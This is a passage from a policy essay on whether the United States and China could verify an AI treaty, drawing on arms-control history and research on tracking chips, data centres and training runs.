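If trust decides the outcome, Washington could also cause a race by wrongly believing that Beijing is already racing, because Beijing would have good reason to join in once Washington started. Katzke and Futerman recommend separating a race for superintelligence from the older American aim of staying ahead in technology generally. The United States could still pursue that older aim without starting a superintelligence project. But general-purpose models serve both aims, so the security dilemma would remain.

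### What a change of belief would look like

Speeches are poor evidence, because a state that intends to race gains from sounding worried if this persuades its rival to slow down. Costly choices are more informative. The values of *L* from the example, with *r* at 0, correspond to different behaviour:

| What a government believes | What it should do | Evidence to look for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared loss below 10 | Race, unless cheating on a treaty brings punishment | It refuses to slow down even when it can see its rival doing so |
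| Between 10 and 20 | Offer to stop if its rival does | It proposes mutual limits on its own best systems and accepts checks on them |
| Above 20 | Stop alone | It halts its own leading developers without waiting for a deal |

Neither government has done what the last row describes. If Washington moved into the middle row, the change would probably appear first in chip policy. If American officials offered China more chips in return for verified limits on training in both countries, they would be trading part of their lead for safety. Tighter chip controls on China would also suggest fear of the technology itself, but only if they came with limits on American developers.

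Another useful test is whether a government helps its rival with safety. If it believes in a shared danger, it wants the rival's AI to be controllable and so has a reason to give away methods for containing and testing models. If it cares mainly about its lead, it would keep those methods to itself, particularly if they also made the rival's systems more useful. Thorbecke suggests direct channels through which companies and researchers in the two countries could share safety information. The information companies were willing to send would be better evidence than the existence of the channels.

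A significant change in Beijing would be an order that holds back a Chinese company, such as one delaying a powerful model that failed a test for loss of control, or one limiting systems that improve themselves. If China instead gathered scarce chips into a single secret project, exempted it from domestic safety rules and stopped its companies from publishing their best models, the claim that it mainly wants adoption would become hard to believe, regardless of what was published in Qiushi.

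## Could compliance be checked without giving away secrets?

Before a government limits its own AI, it will want evidence that its rival has done the same, but the rival can supply most of that evidence only by showing outsiders things it normally hides. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency-security trade-off and consider it the main obstacle to arms control. They argue that fear of cheating cannot fully explain why agreements are rare, because a state that wanted to prove its compliance could let inspectors go wherever they liked. In their theory, states usually refuse because that access would also expose what they need to keep secret.

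### How inspections can endanger the inspected state

The theory models two states, one that could build weapons and another that watches it and can respond by arming, attacking or imposing sanctions. A deal spares both states the expense and harm of these actions, and the watching state uses part of what it saves to reward the other for staying unarmed. Monitoring has to catch cheating often enough to deter it. But inspectors also learn where the inspected state is weak, and if they learn too much, the watching state would do better to break the deal and exploit those weaknesses. No deal is possible if deterring cheating requires more monitoring than the inspected state can safely allow.

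Satellites and spies can sometimes gather the minimum information needed to check compliance without the monitored state's help. Coe and Vaynman call an agreement checked this way a closed deal. An open deal needs the monitored state's cooperation, usually through inspections.

Some invented numbers show how the minimum moves. Suppose a secret weapons programme costs 1 a year and has a 10% chance of success each year, and that the benefits of the deal are worth 30 to the state running the programme. The state loses those benefits if monitors catch the programme, or if it succeeds and everyone sees the new weapon. Leaving out any discount for future years, the state will comply only if

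30 × (0.1 + 0.9*m*) ≥ 0.1*G* − 1,

where *m* is the chance that monitors catch an unfinished programme in a given year and *G* is the gain from success. For a gain of 100, *m* has to be at least 22%. For 200 it has to be 59%, and for 300 it has to be 96%. Frequent checks make this much easier. With monthly checks, an 8% chance of catching the programme each month would deter a state even from a gain of 300, because the programme would have little chance of finishing between checks.

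Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed nothing an enemy could use, a deal would be possible however strong the temptation to cheat, because monitoring could be as thorough as necessary. A state that saw its rival start to arm would be no worse off than if it had never signed. The fear that a few months' lead in AI might settle the contest therefore raises the amount of inspection a treaty needs, and with it the risk of giving away too much, but does not by itself rule out a treaty. This assumes that news of a breach arrives quickly, which would be difficult if, as Brundage thinks, some dangerous steps in AI might take only hours.

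### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although Saddam Hussein planned to resume them once sanctions ended. He still obstructed UN inspectors, mostly at his palaces and at the Special Security Office. Inspectors needed to question that office's staff because it hid the weapons programmes, but it also protected Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman think the war would not have happened if inspections had posed no danger to Saddam. This is their shakiest conclusion, since a government that already wanted to remove him might have invaded anyway.

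Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships in the Washington and London naval treaties but never limited armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them. Aircraft were harder to monitor because a factory that made civilian planes could soon make bombers. Inspectors could have told the difference, as Allied supervision of Germany after the First World War had shown. But Britain had let its stocks of war material run down and did not want France, which relied on a British guarantee, to see what one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

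In 1964, during the Cold War, the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers that would have required inspections of weapons factories. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately decided that they could not accept such inspections either. By 1972 satellites could count missile silos, and the two governments signed the SALT I agreement, which did not provide for inspectors. According to the online appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the negotiators had switched from limiting missiles to limiting launchers because satellites could see only the launchers.

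The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned missiles on mobile launchers, which satellites could easily miss. Washington first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same access. Critics called the demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have opened even a breakfast-cereal factory to Soviet inspectors. The inspections eventually agreed were much narrower. One Soviet factory made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25, which had identical first stages. An X-ray sensor at the factory gate measured the second stage, which showed which missile was leaving and very little else. By then, Soviet leaders had also concluded that inspections would embarrass their generals more than weaken the country.

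Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. That makes the trade-off important, though we can't tell from three chosen settings how often it prevents a deal. The INF case is the most encouraging for AI, because better engineering made a severe trade-off mild within a few years.

### What AI inspectors would need to see

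A very large data centre is AI's equivalent of a battleship, because it takes a long time to build and is visible from space. The work inside is more like the output of an aircraft factory, because the same chips can answer customers' questions one week and train a cyberweapon the next. Governments could imitate SALT I by limiting the number of very large data centres, with little need for inspectors, but they would also give up the civilian benefits of those sites. Coe and Vaynman point out that the interwar powers could have made a similar exchange by banning the manufacture of all mechanised vehicles. MIRI's ban on large training runs also gives up some civilian benefits to make checking simpler, since it is easier to confirm that nobody is training a large model than that everybody is training one safely.

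Anything less sweeping requires a look at the work itself, and the most useful evidence exposes the most valuable secrets.

| What inspectors would check | What it can show | Secrets it could expose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number and location of chips | How much computing a state could do | Spare capacity, and which sites to attack |
| Power use | Whether a site is running, and roughly how hard | The timing of large projects |
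| Workloads | Whether chips are training a model or running one | Military and intelligence uses; customers' data |
| Training records | How much compute a model took, and what went into it | Algorithms, training data and model weights |

The United States and China would probably worry about protecting different secrets. American companies have the most to lose from theft of their models, while China has been more secretive about how much computing power it has. Coe and Vaynman found that during the Cold War the more open country, the United States, usually demanded inspections and the more closed one resisted them. The same may be true of inspections that count chips, but the United States could well be the one to resist inspections of training records.

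*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' job into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that the models from a state's declared computing came from the training it reported, and that they have the properties the treaty requires. They must also confirm that known data centres are not doing undeclared work, and that the state has no hidden ones. A state that wanted to cheat would exploit whichever task the inspectors did worst, so strong checks on declared sites would achieve little if hidden sites were easy to run. The analysis covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months.

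### Finding the chips

Inspectors could begin at the chip factories. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey for MIRI, Scher and Thiergart (2024) note that fewer than 20 plants fabricate the most advanced chips. They rated a chip register, like those Belfield and MIRI propose, as highly feasible and thought it would take less than a year to set up. The register would reveal who buys chips and how many, information that companies consider sensitive, but nothing about any model.

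Chips already in use are a bigger problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and identified the buildings that house about 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave on the order of a million with no known owner. If those were as powerful as H100s, they could carry out more than thirty training runs at once, each using 10^26 operations and lasting about 100 days. A new treaty would therefore depend heavily on honest declarations at the start.

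A state can use satellites to search for undeclared data centres without its rival's permission. A data centre with about 10,000 H100s draws 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual for a building of its size. One automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s has the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, so it is harder to identify. Small sites are also hard to find in electricity records, because millions of ordinary business customers each use about as much power as a site with 100 H100s. Inspectors would also need the utility's cooperation to see those records.

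Whether this is good enough depends on the treaty. The table shows how long a training run at each of several proposed limits would take at a site just large enough to be detected reliably, and at a much smaller one. The calculations use the same speed as the earlier examples, 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip.

| Limit in operations | Where it comes from | On 10,000 H100s | On 1,000 H100s |
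| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 | MIRI's draft | 3 days | 1 month |
| 10^25 | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 1 month | 9.5 months |
| 10^26 | Belfield's level for extra scrutiny | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 10^27 | Miotti's 2025 plan | 8 years | 79 years |

Satellites could do much of the searching under a limit of 10^26 or higher, but they would be almost useless for enforcing MIRI's lower limit. The figure of 10,000 chips comes from a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out that a state making a serious effort could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

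On-site inspections can settle questions that satellite images leave open. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", but labour-intensive and able to show only what is there on the day. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors count the chips at declared sites and leave security cameras to confirm that nobody moves them. This would show how many chips a site has, but not what they are computing. The most demanding audits, which combine short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and continuous monitoring, are not yet feasible.

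Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, is less hopeful about the paperwork behind such visits. She examined 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a country's nuclear programme and discussed three in detail. She rated an itemised list of the hardware in each data centre as currently low in feasibility, because no organisation has the authority to demand one. Voluntary reports from developers got a medium rating, and only a shared database of public information, such as research papers, patents and shipping records, got a high one. The database needs no government's consent and exposes no secrets, though it would miss anything a state kept out of public view. These ratings fall short of "currently deployable" mostly for political reasons, since anyone allowed into a data centre could easily count its chips.

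### Checking what the chips are doing

Chips themselves could eventually provide some of the evidence. To confirm a chip's location, servers in known places would send it a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby and reveals nothing about its work. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips protect their keys well enough against the best-equipped states. In November 2024 they expected secure versions to take at least two years.

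Chips could also record what they compute. Baker and colleagues think such records might eventually have the smallest margin of error of any verification method. But both governments would have to trust the hardware, and the leading AI chips come from American designers. Beijing would suspect hidden features in an American chip with access to Chinese training data, and Washington would suspect the same of a Chinese chip.

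Separate devices attached to the chips might avoid some of this distrust, because both sides could examine a simple device more easily than an advanced processor. Scher and Thiergart estimated that one version would take one or two years to develop and another year to make and install. Researchers have since proposed several designs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway on the cable that connects a data centre's machines with the outside world. The gateway would keep fingerprints of the traffic, so that auditors could later check a developer's records against them. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a larger system that controls how information moves, to remove the need for any chip that both sides trust. A companion post, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, argues that violations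 only have to be very likely to be detected or too small to matter, rather than physically impossible, because a cheating state wants to stay hidden.

The closest thing yet to the X-ray sensor at the Soviet factory gate measures only how much data passes between machines. During training, machines must constantly exchange updates to the model, but each can work almost alone when running a finished model for users. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested this in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (2026), using two machines with four chips in total. Training sent about 1 gigabyte a second from one machine to the other, about 100,000 times as much as the 10 kilobytes a second sent when answering text questions. A limit of 1 megabyte a second separated the two, although image generation peaked at 700 kilobytes a second.

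An inspector using this method would see the volume of traffic and learn almost nothing about the model. The method is also cheap and needs no new chips. But it cannot show which model a site is running or for what purpose, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test it on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from many of its own attempts. They also call their version "trivially spoofable" because it relies on software that the inspected company controls. They have shown that the signal exists, but not yet that a hostile government could rely on it.

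Rerunning part of the training gives stronger evidence. A developer would keep its code, data and saved versions of the model from different stages of training. Inspectors would then rerun randomly chosen stages and check whether the results matched. They would not need to repeat much. If the developer had falsified 5% of the stages, a random sample of 50 would have a 92% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95^50).

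Inspectors would also have to show that the declared work accounts for nearly all of a site's capacity. In 90 days, 10,000 H100s could perform about 3.1 × 10^25 operations. To rule out a hidden training run of 10^24 operations, inspectors would need to account for about 97% of that capacity, or 99.7% at a site ten times larger. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the total from power meters and similar sensors, which have their own margins of error. A low limit on training therefore requires much more precise accounting as well as a wider search.

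Replay exposes the most secrets of any method, since whoever repeats the training needs the code, the data and the model. The usual proposal is to run the check in a small data centre that both sides helped to secure, and to release only the result. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". But *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from an Oxford University research group, concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, using special-purpose hardware and a jointly verified data centre. It also predicts severe political obstacles to detailed checks on AI in mobile devices such as weapons.

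### What people can reveal

Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews the most ready of their six layers of verification, because both have precedents and need no new technology. An engineer who works on a secret project can reveal it even if the site is too small to spot by satellite. In Iraq, which hid most of its biological weapons programme for years after the Gulf War, inspectors learned the truth only after Saddam's son-in-law defected in a family quarrel. Inspectors can't count on such defections, though, because they can't plan the events that cause them.

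These methods work better when more people know about a violation and those people are less loyal, so they suit a project with thousands of staff much better than one with twenty. Interviews can also expose other secrets, as in Iraq, because people who know about a violation usually know those too. A researcher who can confirm that a laboratory stayed under a training limit can probably also explain its best algorithms. Baker and colleagues would restrict what whistleblowers may report and keep their reports confidential. That protects company secrets, but a government that considers such reports treason might still punish the whistleblowers.

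Evidence from people matters most if a treaty restricts research, as MIRI's draft does. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check such restrictions, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code. Scher warns that some are not ready and that others may prove undesirable. Much of the evidence would come from researchers' conversations, code and notes, so the trade-off between checking compliance and protecting secrets is probably more severe here than for any limit on hardware.

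### How much several layers add

If three independent methods each miss a hidden site half the time, the chance that all three miss it is one in eight (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). With six such methods, the chance falls to one in 64. This is why Baker and colleagues recommend several layers of checks, none of which has to be very good.

The calculation fails if the methods have the same blind spots. A small site with few staff gives satellites less to see, draws less power and employs fewer people who might talk. Suppose that a quarter of hidden sites are invisible to every method, and that each method misses a third of the others. Each method still misses half of all sites, since 0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.5. But three methods together now miss

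0.25 + 0.75 × (1/3)^3 ≈ 28%,

which is more than twice the original figure.

| Number of methods | Sites missed if methods are independent | Sites missed if a quarter are invisible to all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 28% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 25% |

Adding more methods of the same kind after the third hardly helps. A method that could detect even some of the sites the others miss would help more than several improvements to those methods. Registering chips at the factory is the best candidate because it works equally well for small and large sites, at least for chips made after the treaty begins.

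False alarms add up as well. If each of three methods wrongly accuses a compliant state in 5% of years, the state will be falsely accused in about one year in seven. Coe and Vaynman note that this makes a deal harder to sustain, because a state has less reason to comply if it may be punished anyway. If the methods are independent, waiting until two of the three agree would cut false accusations to less than 1% of years, but inspectors would then catch only half of the hidden sites. Krawec thinks the IAEA's system works because it compares different kinds of evidence, and recommends that AI inspectors do the same with public sources, developers' reports and their own measurements. After one suspicious sign, inspectors would look more closely before making an accusation.

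In the earlier example with yearly checks, a 72% chance of detection would deter a state that stood to gain 200 from cheating, but not one that stood to gain 300. The same inspections could therefore be adequate for a treaty about ordinary commercial advantage but too weak for one about superintelligence.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Better algorithms have made checking harder. Koopmanschap and Barten found that as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, the search for hidden sites would be the first part of a verification system to fail. They found that monitoring known chips and tracking new ones should both remain workable, although the costs would rise. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today. If the requirement falls threefold a year, 10,000 chips, the limit of reliable satellite detection, will be enough in about two years. If it falls tenfold a year,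 that will take one year.

Spreading a training run across several sites makes the same problem worse, because the size of a building is then a weaker guide to the size of the run. Scher and Thiergart would therefore focus on tracking chips rather than looking for data centres. But when Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested a training method that cut the data sent between machines from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, its traffic still stood out clearly from ordinary use. They warn that traffic from later methods might not stand out.

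Inspectors can oversee how people use a model only if they know where every copy is, so Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside a few secure data centres. This is impossible once the weights are public. But a company that has published its weights has fewer secrets left to lose, so it has less reason to object when inspectors ask to test the model or repeat part of its training.

The most encouraging change is that researchers have begun to build the technology, most of which existed only on paper in 2024. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, two groups, Ulyssean and Amodo, have since built prototype devices that intercept traffic between AI chips, and Amodo has also built one that limits it. These are still a long way from a working inspection system. Sarbakysh and Moskvin used four chips, while the sites that matter most have tens of thousands. Because no government will rely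 on a device that only its inventors have tested, Baker and colleagues want companies to run pilot programmes and expert teams to try to break the designs.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides could also help with inspections by examining a rival's model and reporting only whether it complied. Such a system would be close to the neutral third party that Coe and Vaynman say could remove the trade-off between checking compliance and protecting secrets. But the two governments would first have to agree that the AI inspector was honest and secure, which is a trust problem similar to the one it was meant to solve.

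How severe the trade-off is may depend on timing. Scher and Thiergart point out that governments can often make up for missing technology by granting more access. If an accident suddenly persuaded Washington and Beijing to sign a treaty, they could send inspectors, install cameras and interview staff almost at once. These methods resemble the ones Saddam feared and the "anytime, anywhere" visits that neither superpower would accept in the 1980s. Devices that might check compliance while revealing very little would take perhaps two or three more years, unless governments had already paid for the work.

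## What the record of treaties on dual-use technology shows

Governments have let inspectors into nuclear plants and chemical factories, but they have never agreed on a way to inspect satellites or software. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) try to explain such differences by looking at the technologies. They point out that almost everything an army uses has a civilian counterpart, and that every modern arms control agreement has covered technology with at least some civilian use. The fact that AI is dual-use is therefore a poor guide to whether states can limit it.

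### Two properties of a technology

One of the properties Vaynman and Volpe examine is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. They judge it by an object's appearance, how much its civilian and military production overlap, how armed forces deploy it, and how fast an owner could convert a civilian version. Battleships are highly distinguishable because they carry heavy guns and armour and require specialised construction, while biotechnology is not, because a laboratory can grow the same microbe for a vaccine or a weapon.

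The other property, integration, is how widely a technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy. It determines what else inspectors might learn. Inspectors at a nuclear power station learn very little about a country's tanks or submarines. But inspectors who visit a drone factory to confirm that it makes no armed drones could also learn about valuable commercial designs and the country's capacity to make other military drones.

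Each property affects one side of the trade-off between checking compliance and protecting secrets. If outsiders cannot tell the two uses apart, inspectors need to see more. If the technology is everywhere, letting them see it is more dangerous. This leads to four predictions:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects for agreement | Agreement possible if states rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections |
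| **Hard to tell apart** | Agreement possible if it is narrow and inspections are intrusive | "Dead zone", where agreement is least likely |

### What 29 cases show

Vaynman and Volpe tested these predictions on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons, or as vehicles for weapons, since the Industrial Revolution. Some technologies changed so much that they count as two cases, for a total of 29 cases. Vaynman and Volpe used a written code book to grade each case high or low on distinguishability, and separately on military and civilian integration. They then examined the negotiations and any agreements that followed. To avoid missing successes, they checked their list against every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010.

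Counting up Vaynman and Volpe's case list gives these results:

| Combination | Cases | With an agreement | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to tell apart, few uses | 2 | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970; early satellites |
| Easy to tell apart, many uses | 16 | 16, of which victors imposed 3 on defeated countries | Warships, aircraft, artillery |
| Hard to tell apart, few uses | 6 | 3 | Nuclear technology, hypersonic vehicles |
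| Hard to tell apart, many uses | 5 | 1 | Cyber weapons, recent drones, later satellites |

The only agreement in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no system of inspection. Vaynman and Volpe judge that 23 of the 29 cases strongly support their theory, one supports it moderately, five are neutral and none counts against it. This result is suspiciously good, given that they both devised the theory and graded the cases.

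Distinguishability clearly matters. States reached agreements in all 18 cases where outsiders could tell military uses from civilian ones, but in only 4 of the 11 where they could not. The evidence that integration, or how many uses a technology has, also matters is much weaker. Among those 11 cases, agreements exist for three of the six technologies with few uses and one of the five with many. If the four agreements had been distributed at random among the 11 cases, the five technologies with many uses would have had one or none about 35% of the time.

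The difference also depends on how one case is classified. In their appendix, Vaynman and Volpe give chemical technology and modern biotechnology identical grades, since both have few military uses and many civilian ones. But they put only biotechnology in the dead zone, because negotiators overcame the chemical industry's objections to inspection but not the biotechnology industry's. This is reasonable as history, but it comes close to using the outcome to choose the category. If chemical technology were also in the dead zone, agreements would exist for two of the six cases there and two of the five in the adjacent category, which are similar rates.

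One case that seems to support the dead zone is also doubtful. Vaynman and Volpe count motor vehicles as strong support, although their data include no attempt to limit them. States may have had no reason to try.

Technologies that changed over time provide better evidence. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme, so the missile freeze that Moscow rejected in 1964 would have needed inspectors in both programmes. By the early 1970s most long-range missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still left from well-known launch sites. American analysts could easily tell the two apart, and the SALT talks succeeded without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman credited satellites for this success. Satellite monitoring improved at about the same time as missiles became distinguishable from space rockets,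 so the case cannot show which change mattered more.

Satellites became harder to distinguish from weapons. In 1967 the Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections there, because American officials thought their own intelligence could tell a bomb from a scientific satellite. During the 1970s both superpowers built spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair or sabotage it. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons then failed three times between 1978 and 1989. The Soviets wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon, and the Americans could not find a way to prove it wasn't one. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the disclosures needed to check a ban could create "an unacceptable risk".

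The superpowers signed SALT II in 1979 and the INF Treaty in 1987, during the same years they failed to agree on satellites, so poor relations cannot fully explain that failure. This contrast is the best evidence for the dead zone.

### Where AI belongs

AI is not one of the 24 technologies. The data cover weapons and the vehicles that carry them, but leave out components and technologies that only improve weapons. In the appendix, Vaynman and Volpe grade a few of the excluded technologies for illustration. They rate semiconductors and high-performance computers as widely used, with military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart.

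Vaynman and Volpe conclude that AI falls in the dead zone and that efforts to control it "will face insurmountable challenges". They expect military AI to look like civilian AI, with any sign of its purpose buried in the code. Inspectors would need access to a system's inner workings, and states would refuse because this might reveal how other weapons or products work. They think these obstacles would remain even if governments understood AI's effects much better.

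The argument is convincing for AI in general, since a civilian model may need no conversion for military use. Civilian and military uses are harder to tell apart for software on all four tests than for nuclear technology, where a state must still enrich its uranium further and build a bomb.

This argument is less convincing for a cap on all very large training runs. The cap would apply to civilian runs too, so inspectors could judge a run by its size, as naval attachés once judged battleships.

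The largest training sites may also count as having few uses. Belfield pointed out that inspectors could leave most of the computing industry alone. On this reading, a training cap resembles controls on nuclear technology, which is hard to classify but confined to a few special facilities. States have accepted intrusive inspections under those conditions.

But a uranium plant deals only with uranium, whereas a data centre that trains a model this month may serve banks, hospitals and an intelligence agency next month. Vaynman and Volpe warn that inspectors who come to a shared site to check one activity can learn about the others. The problem will probably get worse as more of the economy moves onto the same machines, much as it did when commercial and military users came to depend on satellites. AI as a whole belongs in the dead zone, and the largest training runs seem to be near its edge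 and moving further in.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting behaviour instead of capabilities. Outsiders can often see an attack without inspecting the weapon. The 1925 Geneva Protocol took this approach, prohibiting the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but letting states keep making them. An AI treaty might forbid attacks on power grids, for instance. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that other states could then respond only after the damage is done. Such a delay may be tolerable for a cyberattack, but not for a superintelligence that has escaped human control.

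### Four attempts at control

The best-known attempts to limit dual-use technology differed in what they covered, who stood to gain and how the parties planned to check.

| | What it limited | Who stood to gain | How parties would check | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naval treaties, 1922 and 1930 | The number and size of warships | All saved money; Britain and the United States kept the largest fleets | Their own intelligence | The limits lapsed at the end of 1936 |
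| Baruch Plan, 1946 | All dangerous nuclear work | Mainly the United States | An international authority with inspectors | The Soviet Union refused |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Developing, making and keeping biological weapons | States without such weapons; any state that cheated | No inspections | The Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Making, keeping and using chemical weapons | Nearly all members | Declarations and inspections, including of industry | Members destroyed their declared stocks; a few states cheated |

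Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain and the United States each accepted a ceiling of 525,000 tons of battleships, and France and Italy accepted 175,000 tons each. Japan accepted 315,000 tons, three-fifths of the American ceiling, partly because Britain and the United States promised not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific. The American negotiators also knew how far they could push Japan, because their codebreakers were reading Tokyo's instructions to its delegates.

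The parties to the Washington treaty scrapped dozens of ships they had built or begun. But the treaty limited the size of cruisers and not their number, and the navies started a new race to build the largest cruisers it allowed. The London treaty of 1930 closed this gap for Britain, Japan and the United States. Many Japanese officers resented the unequal ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty.

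These treaties are the best evidence that rivals can accept unequal limits, provided the weaker party gets something else in return. An AI treaty between the United States and China would probably need a similar exchange. The cruisers are also a warning that competition tends to move to whatever a treaty leaves open. If a treaty capped training runs, competition would move to better algorithms and new uses for existing models.

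On 14 June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented his government's plan, known as the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material, and would license and inspect the rest. No state could use its veto in the Security Council to escape punishment for a violation. The United States, which had about nine bombs, would stop making more and give up the ones it had, but only after the controls were working.

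Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order: states would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones, then discuss controls. When the UN's atomic energy commission voted at the end of December, ten members supported the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

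The two governments were arguing about who would have to trust the other first. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory while only the United States had the bomb. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have disarmed without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb of its own. The Soviet Union was building one, and Stalin might well have rejected any plan that stopped him.

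This case is hard to explain with Vaynman and Volpe's argument. They rate nuclear technology the same for the whole period from 1945 to 2020, so its properties cannot explain why the Baruch Plan failed and the Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded. The four efforts whose outcomes they examine all began in 1968 or later. A better explanation is that the later treaty let the superpowers keep their nuclear weapons. For AI, where the United States has a large lead in computing power but no monopoly, the order of concessions could again matter more than the quality of the inspections. An agreement could ease this problem by having both sides make concessions in small, matching steps.

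The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but lets states keep dangerous microbes for medicine and defence, in quantities that those purposes justify. Its drafters deliberately left out inspections, which the Soviet Union would have found unacceptable. The United States had already decided to end its own biological weapons programme because it saw little military value in such weapons. According to Vaynman and Volpe, it assumed that Moscow would likewise have little reason to cheat.

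The Soviet Union had reached the opposite conclusion. After signing, it expanded its programme and hid much of the work in Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments suspected the truth but could not prove it, and they learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

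Vaynman and Volpe suggest that having no treaty might have been better than having one that states could violate so easily. That seems too harsh, because the United States gave up weapons it did not want, so cheating by others did it fairly little harm. An AI treaty without inspections would be more dangerous, because a state that honoured it would be holding back a technology it wanted while its rival might be pulling ahead in secret.

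The Soviet Union hid its cheating for more than fifteen years, even though tens of thousands of people took part in the programme. Staff at a secret AI project might be just as silent, at least in a closed society. Satellites would be more likely to find such a project than they were to find Soviet laboratories, but only while dangerous models need large sites.

**The Chemical Weapons Convention.** This treaty succeeded even though the chemical industry sells between $3 trillion and $4 trillion of products a year and many of its plants could make poison gas. The negotiators dealt with this overlap by sorting chemicals into three lists. The first contains warfare agents and other substances with almost no peaceful use, the second contains chemicals that industry needs in small quantities, and the third contains substances such as phosgene that factories use in bulk. The rules are strictest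 for the warfare agents.

Countries can open their factories to inspectors and still protect their secrets. Under "managed access", the host may cover sensitive equipment or lock papers in a safe while inspectors look at the rest. The Soviet Union accepted mandatory inspections in 1987, and Western governments then persuaded their own chemical companies to accept them. Vaynman and Volpe explain that these companies were already used to government inspectors, and that chemical manufacturing was a mature business with few secrets worth stealing.

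By July 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared, though Syria had left some of its weapons undeclared. In the treaty's first 25 years, no member used its strongest check, a short-notice inspection of a suspected site. Governments may have feared making an embarrassing mistake or facing a demand to inspect their own sites in return.

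AI companies look more like the drug companies that lobbied against biological inspections than like chemical companies. Few have much experience with government inspectors, but that could change if countries began licensing and inspecting their own AI developers. This national regulation would then make a treaty easier to reach, whatever its effect on safety.

### What treaties achieve, and when rivals sign them

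In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Hoffman, Baral and colleagues reviewed 224 studies of what treaties achieve and combined the 82 better ones in a statistical analysis. They found that treaties mostly failed, except those on trade and finance, which consistently worked. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman advise governments that enforcement mechanisms could make other kinds of treaty more effective.

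This is discouraging for AI, because a treaty would be hard to enforce against a great power. But when a country breaks a trade agreement, other members can cut off its access to markets it uses every day, and they don't need a Security Council vote to do it. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would work similarly, at least for states that cannot make their own chips.

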